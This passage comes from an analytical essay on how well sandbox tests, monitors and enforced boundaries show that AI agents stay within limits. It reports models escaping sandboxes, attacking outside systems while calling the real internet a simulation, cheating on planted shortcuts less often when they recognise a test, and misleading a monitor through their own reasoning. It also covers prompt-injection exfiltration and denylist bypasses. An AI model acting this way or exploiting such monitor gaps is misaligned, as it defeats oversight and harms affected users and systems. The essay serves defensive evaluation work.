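Results also don't transfer well between tests. Mythos 5.1 never tried to leave the simulated sandbox in the coding test, yet in Siren it misused something outside the sandbox in 12.7% of tests. The two tests differ in their tasks, bait and surroundings, so both results can be right, but a developer who had only the first would have reported that the model stays inside the sandbox. Opus 5 was just as inconsistent when researchers replayed the incident transcripts with it in place of the original model. It declined to proceed every time at the decisive point in the Mythos 5 transcript, but almost always went ahead at the corresponding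 point in the research model's transcript.

### What training changes

Comparisons between successive models suggest that training can greatly reduce harmful actions. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of Anthropic's published test results, lists failure rates of 25.0% for Opus 4.5, 8.2% for Opus 4.6 and 0.8% for Mythos Preview on a test of destructive actions against live systems. The models differ in many ways, so the trend can't show which part of the training was responsible. Similarly, Anthropic thinks that training on boundaries helped its newest models do better on Siren, but it has not fully worked out why they improved.

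Two experiments come closer to isolating the cause. In the first, Anthropic took a version of Mythos 5 from midway through reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model earns rewards for its results, and continued its training in two ways. One branch became the released Mythos 5. The other trained on a wider set of tasks designed to teach limits, typically tasks that a legitimate obstacle makes impossible, where the model earns its reward only by accepting failure. A grader then scored the starting version and both branches from 1 (best) to 10 for biased reasoning, one of the two faults Anthropic had identified in the incidents. The starting version averaged about 5.2, the released model 4.1, and the branch trained on the wider set 2.8.

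In the second experiment, Anthropic deliberately trained a variant of Opus 4.8 on 80 real training tasks in which a model could earn its reward by cheating. It then put the variant into a simplified simulation of the attack on Hugging Face. The variant carried out the attack in 38% of runs, while none of the eight production models Anthropic tested ever did. The exploits were easy by design, so the difference reflects the models' dispositions rather than their skill.

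Training evidently changes the attempt rate, but it is less clear that a developer can tell by how much, and the history of Mythos 5 is not encouraging. Anthropic trained two full versions, one with some early tasks that teach limits and one without. In its tests at the time, the version without them did slightly worse, but the difference was within the variation Anthropic had seen between previous training runs. Employees found that version much more usable, and Anthropic released it. The company now considers removing the tasks a mistake that likely contributed to the model's unusually bad behavior.

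### A request from the user

Training and rules both depend on the model being able to tell a forbidden action from a permitted one. In a controlled internal exercise in February 2026, an Anthropic researcher tested a case where the model had little chance of telling the difference. The researcher tricked a colleague into giving Claude Code a request that looked like routine work but would send login credentials to an outside address. Claude carried out the request in 24 of 25 tries.

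Anthropic explains that its models' defenses depend on what the user intends, and here the user had typed the request. It adds that a human contractor given the same instructions would have done the same. The much lower success rate of prompt injection against Opus 4.7 is not comparable, because injected text usually comes from a file or web page, which a model can learn to distrust. All 25 tries repeated a single request, so they measure how reliably one attack works, not what share of such attacks would succeed.

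Making the model more obedient would not have helped, because it failed by obeying. Anthropic concludes that the only effective defense in this case is in the environment: network controls that block the transfer whatever its purpose, and file limits that prevent the agent from accessing the credentials.

### Evaluation awareness

All these results come from tests, and models increasingly recognize tests. In Anthropic's latest measurements, an investigator reviews each transcript from an automated behavior audit, using tools that read the model's internal activity as well as its text, and a judge scores the transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the model internally treated the situation as a test and this affected a concrete choice. 43% of Claude Mythos 5.2's transcripts reached that level, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

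In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports the figures but objects that they omit what a reader most needs to know: whether awareness made the model behave better or worse, and by how much. Anthropic counts how often awareness influenced a choice but gives little or no estimate of that effect. The essay's term for the unmeasured property is evaluation invariance, the extent to which a model acts the same whether or not it thinks someone is testing it. A model with this property could recognize every test and still give trustworthy results.

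The evidence on the direction of the effect is mixed. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) took a task with a tempting shortcut and added one line telling the model that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behavior. With that line, Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 7% of runs, down from 34%, while its predecessor, Fable 5.1, went only from 57% to 53%. The experiment took a couple of days and used one environment, and peralice calls it very tentative. If the result holds up, a test that Fable 5.2 recognizes could make the model look several times more honest than it is.

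In Anthropic's capture-the-flag simulation, awareness of being in a simulation seems to have had the opposite effect. In every run with severe harm, the model's reasoning treated something in the scenario as fake. Mythos 5 usually took the whole environment to be fake, but in 24% of the harmful runs it doubted only the people, whom it took for bots or actors. Anthropic acknowledges that it cannot remove this confounding factor, because the models were right about being in a simulation. The test may therefore overstate the harm they would do in a setting they believed was real. The summer's incidents make this less reassuring, because Mythos 5 described the real internet as a simulation during them.

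The two findings are easier to reconcile if "this is a test" can mean either that somebody is grading the model's conduct, which is a reason for care, or that nothing in the scenario is real, which can become an excuse. A single awareness score does not distinguish the two meanings.

A model's written reasoning does not reliably show whether it is aware of being evaluated. *where we are on evaluation awareness*, an overview, cites a case in which a Mythos model acted on such awareness with no trace of it in its reasoning. *eval related prompt cues predicted refusal shifts across 32k*, a study of about 32,000 runs on six models, found that the framing of the prompt, as a test or as real use, predicted changes in refusals more reliably than any awareness the models expressed. These correlations do not establish what was happening inside the models.

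Developers have had difficulty training away models' awareness of being tested and hiding the test from them. In his talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Marius Hobbhahn describes a small training run from which his team had removed the examples that showed awareness. Awareness still rose during training. For *What can sandboxed AI agents learn about their evaluation environments?*, UK AISI put an open-source agent in a sandbox and took some steps to hide where it was. The agent still identified the institute by name, inferred who one of its human operators was, and pieced together a timeline of some of the institute's research.

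In a further result from peralice, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time across a set of tasks with planted shortcuts, against roughly 30% for Opus 5.5. But Fable 5.2 also cheated on an ordinary programming task whose scoring happened to have exploitable flaws, so it may have learned to avoid only shortcuts that look like traps. Siren's scenarios are traps too. Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released alongside Fable 5.2, is among the models that misused Siren's bait least, and some of that low rate may reflect an ability to spot the bait.

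## How much a clean test record can prove

Several of Anthropic's experiments recorded zero failures. Opus 4.7 left the real company alone in every rerun that included a note prohibiting access, and five models misused nothing in Siren once all three safeguards were on. Zero failures in a test is compatible with a range of true failure rates, and a short calculation shows how high the true rate could be.

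### The rule of three

Suppose a model does the forbidden thing in a fraction *p* of situations like those in the test. If the trials are independent, meaning that the result of one does not change the odds in the next, the probability that the model gets through *n* trials without doing the forbidden thing is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A model that fails in 1% of situations would therefore have a perfect record over 48 trials with probability 0.99⁴⁸, or about 62%.

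Statisticians turn the question around and ask how large *p* could be before a perfect record would be a surprise. The usual threshold for surprise is a 5% chance:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so *np* ≈ 3 and

*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

By the rule of three, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate after *n* independent trials without a failure is about 3/*n*. If the rate were above that limit, *n* trials would produce at least one failure more than 95% of the time. The actual rate may be far lower than the limit.

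Anthropic's percentages suggest that it did 48 reruns per condition with Opus 4.7. If so, the rule gives the condition with no failures a limit of 3/48, or about 6%. Any multiple of 48 would also fit the percentages, and with 96 reruns the limit would be about 3%.

Siren has more than 1,700 scenarios. If each ran once and the agent never failed, the upper limit on its failure rate would be about 0.18%. A company whose agent meets 10,000 comparable situations a day could not rule out 18 failures daily.

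Drug researchers use the same rule for side effects that no patient in a trial has had. When a trial reports no cases, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers to ask how thoroughly the investigators looked for them, as well as how many patients they studied and for how long. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* points out that the rule can assign an unobserved side effect a higher frequency than it really has. In a small trial, the upper limit the rule gives mostly reflects the size of the trial.

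Thorough checking matters in AI tests too, because the grader is usually another model and can miss failures. Anthropic's staff could not check all of their graders' verdicts by hand. If a grader misses half of the failures, 48 clean verdicts provide only as much evidence as 24 clean trials, and the upper limit on the failure rate doubles to about 12%.

### Trials that resemble one another

The 48 reruns all started from the same point in one transcript, so the 6% limit applies to that point. Anthropic notes of a similar measurement on Mythos 5 that drawing more samples from the same actions would add very little precision, because the samples are highly correlated. Siren's scenarios share 26 flawed sandboxes. If a model's behavior depended entirely on the sandbox, Siren would amount to 26 trials, with a limit of about 11%. The right figure is presumably between 0.18% and 11%, but we can't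 tell where from the count of zero alone.

The simulated attack on Hugging Face has the same problem. All eight production models scored zero, while the variant trained to cheat had a rate of 38%. The variant's error bar ran from roughly 26% to 52%, which is about the width that 50 runs would give. If the production models also had 50 runs each, each zero is consistent with a true rate of up to 6%. Pooling all 400 runs would bring the limit below 1%, but only if the eight models have similar true rates. The variant gives reason to doubt that, since it was an Opus 4.8 with some extra training.

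A very large number of trials can also be misleading if few of them gave the system a chance to fail. After its incidents, Anthropic searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found the four incidents it already knew about and no others as severe. Dividing 3 by 481 million would give a limit that is far too low, because most of those transcripts probably never gave the model a way to reach anyone. A first scan for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, flagged only 9.2 million of them, and a web address in a transcript does not mean that the network was open.

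### One failure in a billion hours

Aviation faced this problem decades ago, when civil aircraft came to depend on computers that had to fail less than once in a billion hours, or about 114,000 years. By the rule of three, a tester would need three billion hours without a failure to show a rate that low.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) worked through a target ten times as strict for NASA, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight. One copy of such a system would run for an average of about 1.14 million years before its first failure. Testing ten copies at once would cut the average wait for a first failure to 114,000 years, and testing 10,000 would cut it to 114. Even then, one failure is too little data for a good estimate.

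Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked what an observer should expect after a perfect run. If the observer knows nothing else about a program that has run for *t* hours without failing, the chance that it lasts another *s* hours is

*t* / (*t* + *s*).

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the program has an even chance of running another 1,000 hours without one, and a 1 in 11 chance of running another 10,000. Anyone who expects a million hours of safe operation after that test must have had nearly all of that confidence before it began.

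Littlewood and Strigini also considered whether the confidence could come from the developer's track record. If a method has succeeded *n* times out of *n*, and nothing else is known, the chance that it succeeds next time is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). If eight production models never carried out the simulated attack, a ninth would have a 90% chance of being as good. A fix can also introduce a new fault of any size, so confidence in the repaired program requires another long run without failures. The same applies to a model that its developer retrains every few months.

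A fair objection to applying all this to AI is that nobody has to test an agent in real time. A developer can run thousands of copies at once and compress a month of work into minutes. Butler and Finelli allow for this, noting that a system that receives one input a month could meet their target in 16 days if each input takes a tenth of a second to test. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, agree that cheap computing has made very long simulated tests feasible, and add that they never meant to propose a fixed numerical ceiling. They think the doubt then shifts to whether the simulated setting is faithful and whether the program that checks the results is correct.

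For AI agents, doubts about whether test results carry over to other environments already seem to limit what a clean record can prove more than the number of test runs does. In 1993 Littlewood and Strigini wrote that nobody could use tests in one environment to predict a program's reliability in another. Mythos 5.1 had a clean record in the coding test, but Siren found a misuse rate of 12.7%. More runs of the coding test would have lowered the upper limit on the misuse rate without bringing it any closer to 12.7%.

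### A hundred attempts

A failure rate per attempt is of little use without the number of attempts. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, at least one of *k* attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ. In the prompt-injection benchmark that Anthropic cites for Opus 4.7, a single attack succeeds about 0.1% of the time. At that rate, at least one of 100 independent attacks would succeed 9.5% of the time. The measured figure was 5–6% after 100 attempts that adapted to the model's responses.

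Adaptive attackers did worse than blind repetition would have, most likely because weaknesses are concentrated in a few tasks. Suppose each attempt has a 1 in 80 chance of success on 8% of the tasks and no chance on the rest. A single attempt then succeeds 0.1% of the time on average, but at least one of 100 attempts succeeds only 5.7% of the time. Rounding could also explain the gap. A true single-attempt rate of 0.055% would round to 0.1%, but it gives a 5.4% success rate after 100 independent attempts.

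The two explanations give similar results at 100 attempts but not at 1,000. With clustering, the chance of at least one success levels off near 8%, while with independent attempts that each have a 0.055% chance of success, it reaches about 42%. The published figures fit both curves, so a company that expects thousands of attacks needs tests with thousands of attempts.

When successful attacks cluster in a few tasks, a low average success rate over all requests does not protect those tasks. An attacker who finds a request like the credential request that worked in 24 of 25 tries can expect it to succeed almost every time.

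Independence also matters when testers hope that a model will eventually stop. When Anthropic reran its research model from the point where it had abandoned its attack, the model stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of reruns. If the model had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in every ten actions, about 94% of runs would stop within 500 actions. But if its decisions are strongly correlated, most runs might never stop. Anthropic is unsure which is closer to the truth.

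### Multiplying attempts by failures

The product from the database example applies to any enforced constraint:

harm rate = attempt rate × boundary failure rate.

If a model attempts the action in 2% of opportunities and the boundary fails 1% of the time, the harm rate is 0.02%, or one in 5,000. The formula is attractive to testers because it saves so much work. Showing directly that harm occurs less than once in 5,000 opportunities takes 15,000 clean trials. Showing that attempts occur less than 2% of the time takes 150, and showing that the boundary fails less than 1% of the time takes 300. So 450 trials appear to do the work of 15,000. (Each limit has its own 5% chance of being wrong, so confidence in the product could be as low as 90%.)

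The saving depends on the model being no more likely to make an attempt with the boundary open than with it closed. The summer's incidents give good reason to doubt that. According to Anthropic, Opus 4.7 treated the real company as part of its exercise partly because it could reach the company's website from the exercise network. On a closed network, it would have found no website and made no attempt.

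Here is how far wrong the product can go over 10,000 opportunities, if the boundary is open in 1% of them and an open boundary raises the attempt rate from 2% to 82%:

| State of the boundary | Opportunities | Attempts | Harmful outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed | 9,900 | 198 | 0 |
| Open | 100 | 82 | 82 |
| Total | 10,000 | 280 | 82 |

A tester who measured the 2% attempt rate behind a closed boundary and multiplied it by 1% would have predicted two harmful outcomes. The mistake was to use how often the boundary was open overall instead of how often it was open during attempts. The formula holds if both rates describe the same attempts. The model made an attempt in 2.8% of all opportunities, and the boundary was open for 29% of those attempts, so 0.82% of opportunities led to a harmful outcome.

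The 82% in the table is Mythos 5's rate of severe harm in Anthropic's simulated capture-the-flag test, and it is close to a worst case. The attempt rate still has to come from tests with the boundary open, preferably onto a simulated outside world where an attempt does no damage. An average over all runs can't replace it, because the network may have been open in only some of them. The six break-ins Anthropic first counted in 141,006 runs would mean a rate of 0.004% if the network had been open in every run, but about 21% if it had been open in one run out of 5,000.

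### Safeguards that fail together

The formula also fails under common-cause failure, in which one event defeats two safeguards that an assessor counted as independent. Software engineers studied this when they tried to make programs more reliable by having separate teams write several versions and using the majority output. Butler and Finelli consider three versions, each wrong once in a million executions. If the versions fail independently, two or more will be wrong in about three executions out of a trillion. A system that runs once a second would then fail in about one hour out of 100 million. Without independence, its chance of failing in an hour could be anything from zero to about 1%.

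In the best-known experiment, Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Littlewood and Strigini explain that this can happen even when the teams work separately, because some inputs are harder than others. If one version fails on an input, that suggests the input is hard and the next version may fail on it too.

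Ordinary testing is unlikely to reveal the problem. In another example from Butler and Finelli, two versions fail together once in ten million hours, so a century of testing would most likely show no joint failure. An assessor who took that as proof that the versions fail independently would underestimate the risk by a factor of about 300.

AI agents and AI monitors can fail together for a similar reason. In its incident, Mythos 5 kept reasoning that the real internet was a simulation. When Anthropic later ran an offline monitor on the transcript, it flagged only about 1% of the model's actions because it accepted the same reasoning. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about 50%. The same reasoning had led to the harmful actions and weakened the check on them, so multiplying the model's rate of misbehavior by the monitor's average miss rate would have greatly underestimated how often misbehavior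 would go undetected.

A network filter doesn't read the model's reasoning, so that fault can't spread to it. But other causes can affect both the model and its boundary. One careless administrator could load the wrong prompt and leave the network open. A more capable model may be both more persistent when a task is blocked and better at finding a gap.

### What a boundary changes

When a constraint is enforced, engineers can inspect the smaller mechanism that enforces it instead of having to predict everything the model will do. That mechanism has its own failure rate, and the mechanism isn't always small or simple. Johnson and Butler argue in *Design for Validation* that engineers can accurately analyze a system's reliability only if it has few interacting parts and those parts affect one another in simple ways. A database account that inherits rights from a dozen roles doesn't meet these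 conditions, though a credential with a single right comes close.

In Anthropic's products, the widely used isolation software has been dependable, and the part that failed was a network filter the company had written itself. This is roughly what the arithmetic of testing would suggest, because skilled attackers have been trying to break the common tools for years, and no single developer could put its own code through that much testing.

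Repeating the same test on a boundary adds almost no evidence. A server that refuses a deletion command once will refuse the identical command 300 times, so 300 refusals are evidence of a low failure rate only if they cover different commands, routes and settings. However, it is sometimes possible to claim that a fixed rule contains no fault at all, which is rarely possible for a model's behavior. In 2011, Littlewood and Strigini distinguished evidence for this kind of claim, which they call evidence for a system's "probability of perfection," from evidence that a system seldom fails.

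If an engineer is justifiably 99% sure that a boundary has no gap for a given action, the chance that an agent ever gets through is at most 1%, however many times it tries. If a model instead fails independently in 0.1% of attempts, the chance of at least one failure passes 1% at the eleventh attempt and reaches 63% by the thousandth. The boundary's advantage therefore grows with the number of attempts. But if the boundary does have a gap, it is there on every attempt, and an agent that finds it once can use it repeatedly.

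A mathematical proof can raise the engineer's confidence, but Littlewood and Strigini warned that it applies to a formal description of the system, which may differ from the installed system. Either way, the 99% figure applies to only one configuration, and the engineer would have to inspect the boundary again after any change.

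## How to show that an enforced limit really holds

An engineer needs good evidence to be 99% sure that a boundary has no gap. Knowing that the agent runs in a sandbox is some evidence, but the engineer also needs to know what the sandbox checks, whether the agent can change it, and what the agent can reach without going through it.

In the early 1970s, the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, and some of them would write and run their own programs on it. Anderson concluded in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (1972) that commercial systems were not safe for this, because their designers had assumed that users meant no harm and had built controls only to contain accidents. Li, Huang and colleagues argue in *Ring-0 by Default* (2026) that coding agents have a similar history. Agent products treat the model as a cooperative component,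 whereas an operating system assumes that any program it runs may be hostile.

### The reference monitor

Anderson's solution was a reference monitor, a checkpoint between programs and everything they might use. Whenever a program tries to read a file, run another program or use a device, the reference monitor looks up the request in a list of what that user may do, and allows or refuses it. (An AI monitor judges whether an action seems harmful. A reference monitor only compares the request with the list.)

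The mechanism that does the checking has to meet three requirements:

- It is always invoked, so no request can go around it.
- It is tamper-proof, so the programs it checks cannot alter it.
- It is small enough for people to analyze and test completely.

In the database example, the server's permission check plays this role. It examines every command that arrives through the server, and an agent without administrator rights can't edit the list of permissions. But if the agent can also open a backup copy of the data, it can get to the data without invoking the check.

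Anderson used a Honeywell system to show how the requirements work together. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but most of the operating system ran with that check suspended. Even if the operating system itself counts as the checking mechanism, it had 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyze completely, and attack teams had already broken into it several times.

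Rules in a prompt meet none of the three requirements, according to Li and colleagues. A model can act without applying the rule, and other text can override it. The software may drop the rule when it shortens a long conversation. Nobody can check how a model with billions of parameters will treat the rule in every situation.

Real products have trouble with the first requirement too. Li and colleagues ran thirteen experiments on the coding agents Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex CLI and Google's Gemini CLI. They found that access checks applied to individual tools rather than to the whole process, so a file change refused by one tool could be made through another. Testing only the tool that refused would have wrongly suggested that the limit held.

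Proving that a checkpoint works doesn't show that an agent can't bypass it. *Stop Means Stop* (2026) describes a checkpoint for agent software and proves that it enforces its rules if every action with outside effects waits for its approval. The proof was worth doing because the work exposed two bugs, but whether that condition holds depends on where programmers place the checkpoint and on a scanning tool that cannot inspect other suppliers' code. *From Intent to Execution Grant* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) specifies in detail when software should authorize an agent's action, but it also leaves whoever deploys the system to make sure that the agent has no other way to act. Checking is complete only if no other way exists, and *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) relies on isolation to ensure this. An enforced limit therefore needs both a permission check to decide which requests to allow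 and a sandbox to block ways around that check.

### What everything else rests on

Anderson pointed out that any program that runs without the check becomes part of the security mechanism, and must be just as tamper-proof and easy to analyze. The trusted computing base is the full set of parts whose failure could break the limit. For the database agent, it includes the server program, the operating system and hardware beneath it, and every account that can change permissions. It does not include the model, unless the company has a model approve the commands.

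The smaller this set is, the more thoroughly people can check it. The best-known example is seL4, a kernel, which is the core of an operating system and controls what other programs can reach. In *seL4*, Klein, Andronick and colleagues gave a machine-checked proof that the kernel's 8,700 lines of C code do what its specification requires. They assumed that the compiler, the hardware, the startup code and 600 lines of assembly code were correct. Later work also checked the compiled program, so the compiler no longer had to be assumed correct on some types of processor.

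The seL4 proof rules out whole classes of error, including the buffer overflows that attackers have long used to take over operating systems. A further proof, of integrity, shows that untrusted code cannot interfere with trusted code that the designer has separated from it, if the designer set up the system correctly (seL4, *What the Proof Implies*). The untrusted code could be an AI agent, and this guarantee would hold without any proof about the model.

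seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists specific assumptions that remain: about 1,200 lines of startup code work correctly, the hardware works as its makers describe, and devices do not write to memory they should leave alone. The proof that secrets do not leak does not cover timing channels, through which a program can reveal information by how long it takes to do something. The seL4 project also notes that some properties are proven only for certain platforms and configurations.

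For an AI agent, the biggest gap is probably that the kernel enforces whatever permissions it is given, including unwise ones. If an administrator gives the agent a credential that can overwrite every customer record, even a perfectly verified kernel will correctly deliver the commands to overwrite them.

### Five kinds of evidence, from weakest to strongest

Security evaluators have ranked evidence of this sort before. The Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating the security of computer products, defines assurance levels that start with "functionally tested." In the list published by DIN, the German standards institute, the highest is level seven, "formally verified design and tested," which means evaluators still test the product even when its design has been formally verified.

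A similar order makes sense for the limits on an agent:

| Evidence | Example for the database agent | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Design document | A diagram of an account that cannot delete tables | The live system may differ from the design |
| Inspection of the live configuration | A list of every right the account holds today, including inherited ones | The software may not enforce the settings, or another route may exist |
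| Test that forbidden actions fail | On a copy of the database, the server refuses a deletion under the agent's credential | Actions that the tester did not try |
| Adversarial testing | A strong model spends days trying to destroy the copy by any route | A more capable or more patient attacker |
| Formal proof | A proof that the checking code refuses every command outside the account's rights | False assumptions, or rights that are too broad |

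A design document ranks last because it is evidence of what engineers intended. Li and colleagues tested 25 mechanisms whose documentation left unclear whether code or only prompt text enforced the limit. Their experiments agreed with their reading of the documents in 16 cases, refined it in seven and overturned it in two. In those two cases they had expected no protection but found a weak form of it, so documents can understate a limit as well as exaggerate it.

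A limit can pass an ordinary refusal test and still fail adversarial testing. Many companies give their agents a denylist, a list of commands the agent may not run. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) describes a project that had a language model look for ways past 1,709 real denylists and tested those bypasses in a sandbox. Between 69.0% and 98.6% of the lists were fragile, depending on the type of bypass. Someone who tested only the commands on a fragile list could easily have seen all of them refused.

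If a model tries hard for a long time to escape and fails, that is direct evidence for a claim such as "an agent no more capable than this model cannot get out." The model does have to try, because one that held back would also fail to get out. Anderson had little faith in attack teams. He thought their results depended too much on who was on the team, and that if they failed to break in, the security of the system was "unknown." His objection is fair if the aim is to keep out every possible attacker, but it seems too harsh for a claim about a specified attacker.

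A proof is the strongest evidence only for the part of the system it covers. If someone has left the network open, a company will learn more from one attempt to reach an outside address than from any proof about the kernel. All five kinds of evidence can also confirm that a system enforces the wrong rule. Rashidi reviewed 39 papers and found that every enforcement mechanism in them depended on the rule writer being honest, and that none dealt with mistakes in the rules.

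### What Anthropic asks of its test partners

After the incidents of summer 2026, Anthropic asked every organization that tests its unreleased models with reduced cybersecurity safeguards to run each cybersecurity evaluation, by default, in a hardened sandbox with no internet access. The only outside connection goes to the service that runs the model, and the keys to that service stay outside the sandbox. These organizations have to verify this configuration before every evaluation.

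Before the evaluation, the partner also has the model under test attack the sandbox. The model first studies the configuration for weaknesses and then tries to escape, under instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. People supervise closely, the internet stays disconnected, and ideally a second sandbox surrounds the first. Anthropic wants this testing to be long because partners may later run the evaluation thousands of times. A single trial would probably miss an escape route that a model finds in one run out of 1,000.

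These practices would give a partner much better evidence than the shared assumption that Anthropic and Irregular relied on, but they have two weaknesses. First, some evaluations need internet access, so they rely on monitoring instead of a closed network. For these, Anthropic and the partner try to work out whether they can reliably detect and stop a run that leaves its permitted scope. Second, the published practices leave the checking to the partner and do not require anyone else to confirm the result.

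### When the isolation works and the data still gets out

In May 2026 Anthropic described how it contains Claude in three of its products. The standard isolation software held in all three, and the flaws were in the parts Anthropic had built around it.

One set of flaws affected Claude Code's startup. The program asked users whether they trusted a project folder, but it read the folder's settings before they answered. Researchers reported three cases in which code could run before the user had agreed to anything. The question worked properly, but it came too late to be "always invoked." Anthropic fixed this by making the program wait until the user accepts before it reads the settings.

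Another flaw involved Claude Cowork, an agent for general office work. It ran inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system, and could send data only to approved addresses, including Anthropic's own service, which the product needs to function. An outside party showed that instructions hidden in a file could lead Claude to send the user's documents to a stranger's account on that service. The filter worked correctly when it let the data through, because the destination was an approved address.

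Most of the evidence in the table would have shown no problem. The design listed the address, the settings matched the design, and an attempt to reach an unapproved address would have been blocked. All of this evidence supported the claim that Claude could contact only approved addresses, but users cared whether strangers could get their files. Anthropic now thinks of approving an address as permitting every function available there, and its filter also checks that a request carries the session's own credential.

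Strong isolation also made monitoring harder. Many companies run security software that checks their computers for signs of an attack, but this software could not monitor activity inside Cowork's virtual machine. Anthropic lets administrators collect records of events afterward, and concedes that this is not the same as live monitoring.

At first, Cowork ran both code and the software that directs the agent inside the virtual machine, and nothing outside it could grant an exception. But whenever the virtual machine failed to start, the whole product stopped working, so Anthropic moved the directing software out and kept only code execution inside. Anthropic considers the effect on security minimal, but someone who had tested the original version would need to test again.

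Established isolation software also has flaws. Rashidi confirmed one, since repaired, in a program that many container systems depend on. It could let software inside a container reach the host computer's files. At Pwn2Own Berlin 2026, a hacking contest, participants demonstrated flaws in the coding agents Claude Code, Codex and Cursor. The organizers counted only attacks that crossed a security boundary during ordinary use.

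### Approval by people and by monitors

Human approval and AI monitors are weaker gates because they depend on judgment. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that its monitor, auto mode, caught about 83% of overeager actions, but the test included only 52 real ones. With so small a sample, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the monitor detected the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had agreed to it.

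Newer figures are worse for people and somewhat better for the monitor. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the approval rate for permission prompts at 97%, up from about 93%, and describes an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. During each tester's session, the researchers replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The published totals are enough to work out every combination:

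| | Monitor blocked | Monitor allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

People caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands and the monitor caught 89%. Using both would have reduced the number of missed commands only from 116, with the monitor alone, to 110. People also got worse as a session went on, blocking about 17% of dangerous commands early on and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

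The testers worked in an artificial environment, and developers might be more careful with their own projects. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, which makes sense only if they read those requests more carefully than the testers did.

The experiment does have one great strength as evidence about a gate, because the command was dangerous every time. Another of Anthropic's results is weaker evidence, though it looks more impressive. An outside firm made 720 attempts at prompt injection against each of three Claude models with auto mode on, and none succeeded. But with no monitor at all, the average success rate against Anthropic's latest models was 0.09%, or about two attacks in 2,160, so the lack of successes mostly reflects how rarely the models fell for the attacks.

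Both gates also do badly on Anderson's requirements. They are not always invoked. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission prompts turned off, and auto mode lets the agent read files and edit the current project without going through the monitor. To make the monitor harder to manipulate, Anthropic removes the agent's explanations before the monitor reads the record, which closes the route by which Mythos 5's reasoning misled a different monitor. But the agent still writes the commands that the monitor reads, and Li and colleagues count such agent-controlled text as a weakness. Anderson also requires a gate to be small enough to analyze completely, and neither a person nor a language model comes close to meeting that requirement.

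### The weakest-link rule

A company may have excellent evidence about one part of a boundary and none about another. Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo (2026), in *AI Sandboxes*, propose a simple rule for such cases. An assessor lists the kinds of evidence that a claim needs, meaning those whose failure would by itself defeat the claim, and grades each one as absent, weak, moderate or strong. The claim can then be no stronger than the lowest grade:

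*L*(*D*) = min *e*(*d*), taken over every kind of evidence *d* that the claim *D* needs.

Here *e*(*d*) is the grade for one kind of evidence and *L*(*D*) is the most the assessor may grant the claim. Evidence too unclear to grade counts as absent. For containment, a strong grade requires a tested boundary and a tested way to intervene. A plausible design with incomplete testing gets a moderate grade at best.

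One example is an agent that does well on practice websites and tools. Its developer has complete records and can repeat the tests, so two grades are strong. The developer then claims that the agent is safe to use with real accounts. Nobody has shown that any permission would contain the agent there, so the grade for containment is absent and the whole claim is unsupported. It would remain unsupported even if the developer ran the practice tasks another 10,000 times.

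The database company would be in the same position if it had strong evidence that the server refuses deletions but had never looked at what the agent can do through the hosting account. It would then have no support for the claim that the agent cannot delete the database by any route. It could investigate the hosting account or narrow the claim to deletions through the server. Singh and colleagues expressly rule out omitting something because its grade is inconvenient, so the company couldn't keep the broad claim and leave out the hosting account for that reason.

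The rule suits a chain in which every link has to hold. It fits less well when two barriers protect the same thing, because the claim could still hold if one failed. The company would then need strong evidence that the barriers do not fail together. Singh and colleagues warn that a control can fail with the part it protects if both depend on the same sensor, clock or source of authority, and they ask for separate evidence about every added control. They also say that the result is not a probability of safety, and that strong grades throughout do not prove a claim.

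### Why the evidence expires

A new software version, a changed default or an extra permission can make last month's inspection of a system out of date. The change may also come from outside the company. Anthropic notes that a tool running on someone else's servers can start behaving differently at any time after a customer has approved it. Singh and colleagues therefore want records that show how a control was configured, and whether it was active, during the particular run cited as evidence.

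Adversarial test results can also become outdated even if the boundary hasn't changed, because a more capable model may find a gap that its predecessor missed. Rashidi describes a benchmark that builds known kinds of weakness into containers, which capable frontier models found and exploited. A developer who had tested the same containers with a weaker model might have recorded no escapes and concluded that the containers were secure.

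A proof holds up better against a more capable attacker because it covers anything the attacker might do, as long as its assumptions are true. But a more capable attacker is also more likely to find a false assumption, such as that the hardware has no faults, or a route through a part of the system the proof didn't cover.

Adversarial tests need to be repeated with each new generation of models, even if the sandbox stays the same. Anthropic has begun to do this by assigning its unreleased models to try to escape the virtual machines meant to contain them.

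## What logs and monitoring can prove

A boundary that passed every test last month may fail on the job, and a developer usually learns this from records made while the agent works. A log prevents nothing. He and Yu (2026), in *Sovereign Assurance Boundary*, note that audit logs record actions only after the agent has carried them out. The database company can still use a log to support three claims:

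- The server refused a deletion that the agent attempted.
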